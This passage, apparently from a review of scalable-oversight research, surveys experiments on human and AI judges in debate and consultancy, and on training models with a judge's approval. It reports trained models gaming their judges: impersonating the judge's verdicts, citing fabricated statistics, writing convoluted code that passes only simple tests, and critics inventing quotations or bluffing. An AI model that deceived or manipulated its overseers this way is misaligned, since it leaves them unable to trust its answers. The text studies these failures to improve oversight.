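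The longer arguments contained another relevant reason, with supporting facts, so they were more complex in structure as well as longer. A judge who found them more convincing may have been responding sensibly to the extra evidence. The jargon added no information, so a preference for it would be harder to defend.

The researchers also chose debates that were likely to produce an effect. They showed each altered debate to six AI models and generated a new version unless at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure the effect of typical jargon or length. Training debaters on a judge's verdicts would also select for arguments that sway the judge, and might do so much more strongly, so the effect in training could be larger or smaller.

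Few people noticed the alterations. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who read an altered debate reported some bias, but so did 49% of those who read an unaltered one. Only 30% identified the altered side. They had chosen that side less often than the others had (48% compared with 63%), although some may have called it biased because they had already rejected it. They were no more accurate than the other judges, since the altered side was right about half the time.

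Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to have chosen the altered side. But confident judges were more accurate in the experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues. Weighting votes by confidence could still backfire if debaters learn techniques that make judges confident in wrong answers.

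Liu and colleagues suggest helping judges focus on evidence that bears directly on the answer. People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of those who gave other reasons. Most of this gap came from a story about a stolen necklace, in which marks on a carpet pointed to the culprit. There, 85% of those who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others. In a story about a missing quarterback, people who cited physical evidence were right less often than the others (63% compared with 76%). Directing judges to physical evidence would help only where that evidence is decisive. Liu and colleagues also propose checklists, which they did not test.

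### Why accuracy varied so much

Judges did far better in some of these experiments than in others.

| Experiment | Judges | Verified quotations | Right with debate | Right with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Participants who also debated | Yes | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | Trained and selected | Yes | 88% | 78% |
| Carro and colleagues | Online participants, one debate each | No | 57.6% | 48.8% |
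| Liu and colleagues, unaltered debates | Online participants, one debate each | No | 51% | Not tested |

Verified quotations probably explain part of the difference. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is true, and a judge who had not read the story could not find out. Judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment faced a similar problem because they could not look anything up. Liu and colleagues told their debaters to keep to the facts of the story, but the judges could not check whether they did.

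The judges in the two more successful experiments also had much more practice, and Liu and colleagues made their task especially hard by choosing, as the innocent suspect, the one whom earlier readers had most often thought guilty. We therefore can't say how much of the difference in results the quotations account for. If quotations matter as much as Khan and colleagues believe, debate will be most useful where the judge has a trusted source to check. In the asthma case, for example, a debater could quote the hospital's treatment policy only if the hospital had written one down.

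### A complex right argument against a simple wrong one

Michael et al., Khan et al. and Carro et al. all compared right answers with wrong ones, but gave both sides similar length limits. None of them deliberately made one side simpler than the other, so their experiments don't directly test whether human overseers trust simple justifications more than correct complex ones.

Liu and colleagues' experiment covers, at least approximately, all four combinations of right or wrong and simple or complex arguments, if we treat the longer, more technical arguments as complex and the unaltered ones as simple. The decisive comparison came when the researchers altered the argument accusing the culprit, so that judges chose between a complex right argument and a simple wrong one. When they altered the opposing argument instead, the right argument was the simple one and the wrong argument was complex.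 Both arguments always concerned the same crime, so differences between questions could not explain the choice.

The results give no sign that judges trust simple wrong arguments more than complex right ones, and suggest that judges in this setting are more likely to make the opposite mistake of trusting a complex wrong argument over a simple right one. Suppose judges would otherwise be right 51% of the time, and a longer argument gains 11 percentage points whichever side uses it. They would then choose a longer right argument over a shorter wrong one 62% of the time, but a shorter right argument over a longer wrong one 40% of the time. These figures are rough because the 11-point estimate is uncertain and might not apply equally to both sides.

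However, a judge who ignored the extra reason or the jargon could still follow the rest of the accusation. But the correct argument about asthma fails unless the judge understands that the records omit the treatment. An experiment on complexity that judges can't ignore would need correct arguments in which every step is necessary, and wrong arguments that seem complete without those steps.

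## Experiments with AI models as judges

AI models now do much of the judging that people used to do, both in training and in popular language model tests such as AlpacaEval. Researchers also use weak models as stand-ins for human overseers, because models can give far more verdicts than a group of volunteers. Sometimes the AI judge may be the real overseer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that developers could naturally come to use each generation of models to judge the next.

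### Debate, consultancy and answering alone

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, made the first broad comparison of debate, consultancy and direct answering, where the judge answers without help. They used nine sets of questions, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

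Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all nine sets. Compared with direct answering, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, when the article was hidden, but giving the judge the article helped more. When nothing was hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B less accurate. Debate therefore seems to help AI judges mainly by giving them evidence they lack, and less by making difficult reasoning easier to judge.

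Consultancy is easy to beat if the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so Kenton and colleagues also examined open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. On text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, that answer was right 84% of the time. The judge was about as confident in the consultant's wrong answers as in its right ones, so the judge's discriminability was close to zero. If such a judge accepted 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, 84% of the accepted answers would be right, the same share as before judging. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an AI judge in earlier experiments that accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time.

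When a second debater argued against the first debater's answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones. Overall accuracy didn't rise, because right answers far outnumbered wrong ones. With 84 right answers and 16 wrong ones, a judge who accepts one percentage point fewer of the right answers has to reject 5.25 points more of the wrong ones to keep the same accuracy. Debate could still give a better training signal than the accuracy figures suggest, since it rewards fewer wrong answers.

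### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge always saw the whole problem. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a grid puzzle and argued for it. In the debate version, a second copy of that model acted as critic and said whether it agreed. A weaker judge then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. Neither copy had to defend an answer it judged wrong, so the debate was less adversarial than one with assigned sides.

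The table shows how much adding the critic improved the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score, macro-F1, averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by accepting every solution. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Critic and judge | Problems | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
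|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not reliable) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not reliable) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the last two pairs, critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had little to gain from the critic. Those judges also checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its objection instead of testing it. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairs, the study can't show which mattered more. The gains also depended on the judge's instructions, and the large Qwen pair's gain fell to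 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added mathematics problems and concluded that debate helps once the judge passes a certain level of capability.

In the three pairs that benefited, debate cut the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points, while the judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. So debate made these judges better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, not just stricter. Their scores came within three points of the critic's own, which suggests they mostly ended up with the critic's verdict. A judge that does this can't do much better than its critic. Further rounds of argument made almost no difference, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit with less computation.

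A critic can also protect a judge when a system selects the answers that the judge scores highest. Gould and colleagues (2026), working with the research group Arcadia Alignment, generated 50 answers to each question and had a weak judge score them. They calculated how often the system would be right if it drew up to 20 answers and submitted the one with the highest score. Like training on the judge's scores, this method, called best-of-N, favors answers the judge scores highly, but it doesn't change the model.

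Selection can turn a rare error into a common one. Suppose half of a system's answers are right, but 5% of its answers are wrong and score higher than any right one. If the system submits one answer at random, it will be right 50% of the time. If it picks the highest-scoring of 20, the chance that at least one of the misleading answers is among them is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

so the submitted answer will be right at most 36% of the time. Gould and colleagues saw this kind of decline on programming questions, where selection made the system win more often and be right less often. On grid puzzles, by contrast, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points.

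Adding a critique prevented the decline on the programming questions. Choosing the most damaging of many critiques did not clearly improve results further. A rebuttal from the system being judged helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs. The main results come from only 28 questions. The debaters also could not reason privately before they spoke, so critics sometimes raised several false objections before finding the real flaw, and by then the judge had become suspicious of them.

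### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

Cai and colleagues gave their 14 image-reading judges an argument for an answer, with no critic to oppose it. The main set in their test, JUPE, has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that models often misread, with 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones.

A plain explanation gives reasons for the answer, and step-by-step reasoning is the text the model wrote while producing the answer. The persuasive explanations use 41 techniques, including expert endorsement, flattery and threats. The two controls are an all-purpose filler that gives no reasons and an explanation taken from a different question. The table shows the average acceptance rates.

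| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% |
| Plain | 87.4% | 70.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% |
| Deliberately persuasive | 87.4% | 70.1% |
| Empty filler | 74.9% | 54.5% |
| From a different question | 46.0% | 25.5% |

Plain explanations reduced the rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and deliberately persuasive ones reduced it by 12.5. Among the 41 techniques, the amount of persuasive rhetoric in a text did not correlate with its effect. Judges seem to have responded to whether an explanation supported the answer being judged. Filler, which did not support it, made them slightly stricter, and an explanation of something else made them much stricter.

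Like plain explanations, step-by-step and persuasive ones lowered the criterion by about 0.4 without clearly changing discriminability. Most of the damage did not show up in accuracy, because with plain explanations the average judge accepted about nine more right answers along with 12 more wrong ones. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate even though its rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 8 to 10 points, so developers who tracked only accuracy would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

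A relevant explanation could matter more to judges than a correct answer. They accepted 70% of wrong answers with a plain explanation, but only 46% of right answers with an explanation taken from a different question. Some of that distrust is reasonable, since a system that gives irrelevant reasons may be unreliable. When right answers came with no explanation, judges accepted 77% of them, a higher rate than for wrong answers with a plain explanation.

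The explanations also changed verdicts that judges had given with confidence. When judges had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they accepted it 36% to 39% of the time with a supporting explanation and 10% of the time with filler. Knowing the subject protected judges only partly. Cai and colleagues wrote wrong answers to 70 easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time. The judges rejected 84% of these wrong answers without explanations and about 77% with persuasive ones.

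The judges ran at the lowest reasoning settings available, and stronger models now exist. More reasoning might help, although the effect persisted when the researchers asked judges to reason before deciding. JUPE also didn't compare simple justifications with complex ones, and its explanations had about the same length and reading level.

### Two exceptional judges and five instructions

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter, by about the same amount with plain explanations, persuasive ones and filler, so their content apparently had little effect on it. It also reacted least to explanations from other questions. Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even with filler. The extra text may have prompted it to examine the image more carefully. On a separate set of questions about objects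 in pictures, however, explanations made Luna accept more wrong answers.

Cai and colleagues then tried to protect ten of the judges from persuasive explanations by adding one sentence to their instructions. Telling a judge to be conservative about accepting answers worked best on average, raising the rejection of wrong answers by a relative 25%. Telling it to work out its own answer first raised rejection by 13%. Warning it that the explanation might bias it, warning it that the explanation might be persuasive, or asking it to summarise the explanation first had less effect.

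On average, the 14 judges rejected close to 30% of wrong answers that came with persuasive explanations. A 25% improvement would raise a 30% rejection rate to about 37%, still below the 42% that judges rejected when there was no explanation. The effect also varied widely between judges. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points and lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by one point. Developers would have to test an instruction on their own judge before relying on it.

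### Preferences for long and short answers

Researchers can measure a judge's length bias by comparing its accuracy on two kinds of pairs:

length bias = accuracy when the right answer is longer − accuracy when the right answer is shorter

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou et al., 2026) uses this measure but focuses on a related preference for informative answers, which contain more detail and are usually longer. The judges scored above 65% on a set in which the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, but only slightly better than guessing when it was wrong in half of them. For example, a judge that was right 89% of the time when the informative answer was right, and 17% when it was wrong, would score 66% on the original set and 53% on the balanced one. A judge that mostly rewards detail can therefore look competent on an ordinary test.

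Preferring long answers is reasonable if they contain more useful information. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separated length from information by having a model expand 50 answers to almost three times their length without adding facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge preferred the longer version minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

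| Judge | Preference for the longer version, in points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 |
| GPT-4o | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 |

Claude's preference for brevity is a difference of only six pairs, so it is much less certain than Llama's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences for length. When Soumik instead cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of pairs. They could recognise missing content, but three of them also rewarded padding.

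Reward models, which supply the scores in RLHF, can have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong solution (184 words on average), a right solution of about the same length, and a wordy version of the right solution (477 words on average). An older model, DeBERTa, could not tell right solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but favoured the right solution when it was wordy. Several newer models became worse at choosing the right solution when it was wordy. Their developers had selected training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

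This result comes close to a direct test of the question, because the models chose some shorter wrong answers over longer right ones. However, the wordy solutions made the same argument at greater length, without necessarily adding steps. The models were penalising length, which would usually also count against a right answer that needs more steps.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models penalize expressions of doubt. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to right answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A wrong answer stated without qualification can therefore have an advantage over an honest one that expresses doubt.

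### How well corrections for length work

None of the strategies Soumik tested reduced length bias in all the judges. The strategies included showing the answers in both orders, scoring each answer against a list of criteria, and reasoning step by step. Some did make judges agree with people more often. Combining these three raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences from 58.0% to 69.5%.

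Another approach corrects the scores after judging. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a method by Dubois and colleagues that estimates how much length contributes to a model's win rate and subtracts it. The corrected rankings agreed better with those from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. A variant called AdapAlpaca compares answers of similar length instead. Both methods are meant to rank models, and a fair ranking doesn't guarantee that the judge picks the right answer to any one question. Longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, so subtracting the effect of length could also remove credit they deserve.

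Fein and colleagues correct the reward model itself. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h, before it gives a score. They average these lists for wordy right answers and for concise ones, and take the difference as a direction, p, that represents wordiness. After scaling p to length one, they remove that direction from every answer:

corrected h = h − (p · h)p

The correction reduced the bias both in models that favoured length and in models that penalised it. On a general test of reward models, average accuracy was 70.1% before the correction and 69.3% after. Fein and colleagues also had the models choose the best of 64 solutions to each of a new set of mathematics problems. The correction almost eliminated the link between length and reward, but the accuracy of the chosen solutions rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

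### Whether AI judges can stand in for people

AI judges resemble people in some ways that matter for oversight. Zhang and colleagues note that both are less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Both are also more likely to accept an answer when they read an argument for it. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, one-sided explanations raised people's acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by four. In JUPE, plain explanations raised AI judges' acceptance of right and wrong answers about equally. This suggests that AI judges may be less discerning about explanations than people are, but the human groups were small and the two experiments used very different questions.

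People and AI judges differ most clearly in how they respond to formatting. Soumik showed judges the same content as plain prose and in markdown with headings, bold text and bullet points. On 30 pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five AI judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o was close to the human figure. An AI system trained to please one of those four judges could learn to use formatting that people care about much less.

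Debate also seems to affect AI judges and people differently. Most of the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested did not benefit from debates that helped people. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers train models mainly to answer questions directly, which leaves the models unprepared to weigh one argument against another. If so, a weak result with an AI judge may underestimate how much debate would help a person. The result could also be an overestimate, because an AI judge often shares much of its training with the system it judges and may follow that system's arguments more easily than a person would.

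Weak AI judges are more useful for comparing methods of oversight than for measuring a human preference for simplicity. People tended to put more confidence in longer explanations, and Llama and Gemini also favour them, but several of the newer reward models penalise length. An experimenter who used one of those reward models in place of people could find a preference for short, wrong answers when human judges would have favoured long, wrong ones.

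## Experiments that train models on a judge's approval

Most of the judges described so far read answers from systems that had not been trained to win their approval. If training on a judge's approval rewards convincing but wrong reasoning, approval should rise while accuracy stays flat or falls, as in the invented model of a biased judge. Researchers can test this on questions whose answers they know, as long as they don't use those answers in training.

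### People's verdicts before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two small language models and then asked people to judge their answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test (34 on average).

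Three substitutes for human verdicts supplied the reward during training, because having people judge every answer would have cost too much. Two were reward models for the reading task, one trained to imitate verdicts collected by Khan and colleagues and the other trained on people's votes on Chatbot Arena. The third was a rule that rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, chosen because people in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

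After the training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the text in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups judged answers to 250 questions per task from the models before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had written each answer, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
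|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated verdicts | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The false acceptance rate rose by 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 in the last, but the models' accuracy barely improved. With the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy fell by 1.8 points. With the imitated verdicts, people were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

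The published figures also show which answers gained the extra approval. Adding the share of approved answers to the share of wrong verdicts counts every right answer once and every accepted wrong answer twice. For the Chatbot Arena reward, the increase in accepted wrong answers, as a share of all answers, is therefore

(9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points

Almost all of the 9.4-point rise in approval came from wrong answers. If people had only become more willing to accept answers, they would have accepted more right ones too, so they must have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AI judges that Cai and colleagues tested responded differently to explanations, accepting more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

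People spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Error rates rose for at least 71% of the judges in each of the three settings, which means the result didn't come from a few gullible judges either. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

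### What the misleading answers looked like

Wrong programs written after RLHF were more complex, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more tangled branches and loops. In one example, the original model put its main rule in a function called "check", where a reader could easily see the mistake. The trained model's program had no such function. It passed every test the human judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

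According to Wen and colleagues, judges who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, and the trained model was good at passing simple tests. Complexity helped the wrong programs because it kept judges from checking the code by reading it, not because judges admired it. The trained model also made fewer of the common errors that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

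After RLHF, the model's arguments in the reading task were more polished. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model stuck to one answer, its errors of cause and effect were harder to spot, and its evidence was more convincing. One question asked what would happen if funds went to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both models wrongly answered that publishers would gain money. The original model gave a chain of plausible reasons, while the trained model quoted large economic benefits for whole countries, in a passage that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. A human judge cited these statistics as a reason to agree, although a benefit to a country's economy does not show that publishers gain.

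A consistent argument is easier to follow than one that contradicts itself, and that may have helped some of the wrong answers in the reading task win approval. But Wen and colleagues did not compare simple wrong arguments with complex correct ones. In their examples, training favoured whatever passed the judge's checks, producing tidier arguments in the reading task and messier code in the programming task.

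### Flaws in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the code behind these experiments. They concluded that major bugs may have produced much of the effect by making the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit.

In the reading task, the texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one), but the code gave the model only the first 482 or so. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether these fragments contained enough information to settle the questions. In about 88% of cases they did not. A model that answered the remaining 12% perfectly and guessed the rest would be right only

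12% + 88%/2 = 56%

of the time, however long it trained. The reward models had even less to go on, because they never saw the text at all. They could reward an argument for sounding right, but had no way to find out whether it was. The model had little to gain from reading carefully and much to gain from sounding persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems and repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both the model and the reward model the whole text, which required a newer model that could handle longer inputs. They also prompted the newer model to reason before answering and gave the reward model clearer instructions. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

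A further run used the new model and instructions with the earlier, shortened texts. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but the fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or its instructions.

The programming task had milder versions of the same problem. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit gives a model a reason to write dense code whether or not dense code fools anyone, so it may partly explain the loss of readability.

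### What survives the criticism

Chandna and colleagues reran the training for one of the three settings but did not repeat the human part of the study, so nobody has measured how often people accept wrong answers from the corrected model. A model that is right 72% of the time gives fewer wrong answers, but each could still be more persuasive than before.

The original human verdicts also remain valid. The models learned to earn high scores from reward models that could not check their claims, and what they learned persuaded people who could. These readers had the full text for three minutes and still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers. In a reply to the criticism, Wen and colleagues said they deliberately withheld the text from the reward model to imitate overseers who have no time to check long documents.

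That defence is reasonable for some kinds of oversight. In the asthma case, an overseer who doesn't know about the missing treatment data is in much the same position as a reward model without the text, and would reward the argument for discharge. But the defence doesn't apply to the shortened texts, which kept the model from finding the right answer. The experiment is good evidence that training on an uninformed judge's approval can produce answers that mislead people, but weak evidence that RLHF does so when the model and the judge both have the information they need.

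### An AI judge that the model learned to fool

A team at Google DeepMind avoided these problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge takes the place of the human overseer. The team used mathematics questions similar to those in a US invitational contest for strong school students. It measured accuracy against the known answers but kept them out of the training, except in one comparison run.

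The solver was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The solver began slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge read each solution and gave eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts that called the answer right.

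In the debate version, a critic read the solution and argued against it before the judge decided. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model trained in both roles at once. The solver and critic could each reason privately first, and the judge saw only what they chose to present.

The team tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares verdicts with the truth. If RA and RR are the numbers of right answers accepted and rejected, and WA and WR the numbers of wrong answers accepted and rejected, then

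MCC = (RA × WR − WA × RR) / √[(RA + WA)(RA + RR)(WR + WA)(WR + RR)]

A perfect judge scores 1, and one who guesses scores about 0. A judge who accepts 80 of 100 right answers and 40 of 100 wrong ones scores 0.41.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held near its peak. The table shows the highest accuracy on problems outside the training set.

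| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's approval, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's approval, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval and training on true answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The gain is only two percentage points, and the team admits that its statistics overstate the certainty of the result because they treat several answers to the same problem as independent. The comparison also uses only three runs without a critic, four with one, and one trained on true answers. The fall in accuracy after the peak matters more in practice. Developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they would probably train past that point. Without a critic, they would then end up with a worse model than the table suggests.

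### How the solver won approval

The solver without a critic learned to write comments in its solutions as if it were the judge, or as if a critic had already spoken. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. It also learned to use an authoritative tone, rely heavily on mathematical shortcuts and declare the problem itself flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge often repeated the solver's steps and accepted claims that the solver had not justified.

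The shortcuts come closest to the feared outcome, in which judges reward simple, wrong reasoning, because a solution that skips a step has fewer steps to follow. But the team did not measure how much each habit contributed to approval, and a fake verdict wins approval without any reasoning. Solvers with a critic stopped the impersonations but still took shortcuts, and critics learned to point out skipped steps, which often persuaded the judge.

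These tricks also carry over easily to new problems. When the team trained models on only a fifth of the problems, what the models learned from true answers carried over much less well, while their ability to please the judge dropped less. The researchers suggest that a judge makes the same kinds of mistake on every problem, whereas a mathematical technique helps only where it applies. A model could therefore learn to use bad reasoning widely from a few questions on which the judge rewards it.

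The team tried two other remedies, and both did worse than the plain solver. In one, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, much as people do in RLHF. The team hoped that seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing, but the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster.

The other remedy made the solver present its work in short, numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and later fell faster. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, people found planted mistakes most easily in plain steps, but those solutions came from a model that had not trained against the reader. A format that makes honest work easier to check may not help once a system can learn to use it to persuade. The DeepMind team instead suspects that following the format took capacity away from the mathematics.

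### Why critics needed a word limit

Adding a critic created a second model that training could reward for fooling the judge. In the first debate runs of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, critiques had no length limit. They grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. The solver learned little about mathematics from these runs, since it nearly always lost whether or not its answer was right.

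The team therefore limited critiques, but not the solver's solution, to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. The limit restored the balance, and the judge stayed reliable.

A word limit protects the judge from long, empty critiques, but it also rules out long, correct ones, so a critic may not have room to explain a subtle error. A critic can say in a few words that 7 × 8 is 56 and not 54, but may need a page to show that a theorem doesn't apply to the case at hand. In the asthma case, 150 words would be enough to explain that the records omit the treatment, but not to set out the evidence for that claim.

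The team argues that this drawback exists but did not measure it. Peak accuracy was similar at all three word limits, so there is no sign that critics gained from having 150 words instead of 50 on these problems. At 150 words, critics became more aggressive, using bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate. Errors on contest problems may be easy to point out, whereas disputes about research or policy may need longer explanations, so a limit could do more harm there.

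Even within the limits, critics did not become honest. In most runs, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and to raise only errors that changed the answer. It often conceded that a solution was correct early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding earned it no reward. It pointed out genuine gaps, but it also learned to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These objections sometimes won a few of the eight verdicts but seldom a majority.

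In a separate test, the team froze the solver and trained only the critic, using the true answers. The critic learned to label solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The team suggests that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change. A critic that can identify a wrong answer may therefore still fail to convince the judge.

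### When the judge is weaker

The team also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its assessments to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The solver then learned to fool it faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, although early runs with the normal judge had shown no benefit from the reply. With both the critic and the reply, the weakened judge's accuracy nearly matched the normal judge's accuracy with a critic alone.

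The arguments got worse. Facing the weaker judge, critics invented quotations from the solution or falsely said that the solver had misread the problem. Solvers replied in bold and capital letters and accused the critics in turn, but their replies still seem to have drawn the judge's attention back to the mathematics. This is encouraging for debate, because the solver's accuracy improved even though both sides often argued unfairly.

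Debate training also taught solvers to ignore their initial instructions to give wrong answers, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. However, such instructions are a mild form of misalignment, and a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct.

### Rising accuracy with a deceived judge

An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), reports the first success in training debaters to make judges significantly more accurate, after previous attempts had failed. Its debaters argued about texts and had to defend the wrong answer half the time, whereas the DeepMind team's solver chose its own answer, which is closer to how people use AI systems.

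Wells and colleagues (2026) used a similar design at about the same time, with mathematics problems, a weaker AI judge and a critic. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that their solver became more accurate, but their critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The critic made strongly worded claims that solutions were incomplete or inadequate, whether or not they were right. In the longer debates, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

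Accuracy could rise while the judge got worse because a solver still gains from being correct as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. If a judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, most correct solutions go unrewarded, but a correct solution is still three times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one. False rejections like these mainly slow learning.

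The DeepMind team says problem difficulty was a key difference between the experiments. Wells and colleagues used easier problems. Their model could already solve most of them before training, and their judge could already assess most solutions. They apparently made room for improvement by limiting the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind team's problems were hard enough that its model still had much to learn about both solving problems and critiquing solutions.

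Difficulty could matter because it determines how often a critic can win honestly. If the solver is right 95% of the time, an honest critic facing a perfect judge wins only 5% of debates, so almost any further gain has to come from deception. If the solver is right 70% of the time, the critic can win 30% by finding real errors. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the DeepMind team's critics dominated the debates until the team limited how much they could write, and they bluffed when the judge was weak. The two experiments also used different models and training methods, and Wells and colleagues based their main comparison on a single run of each protocol.

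### A penalty on written reasoning

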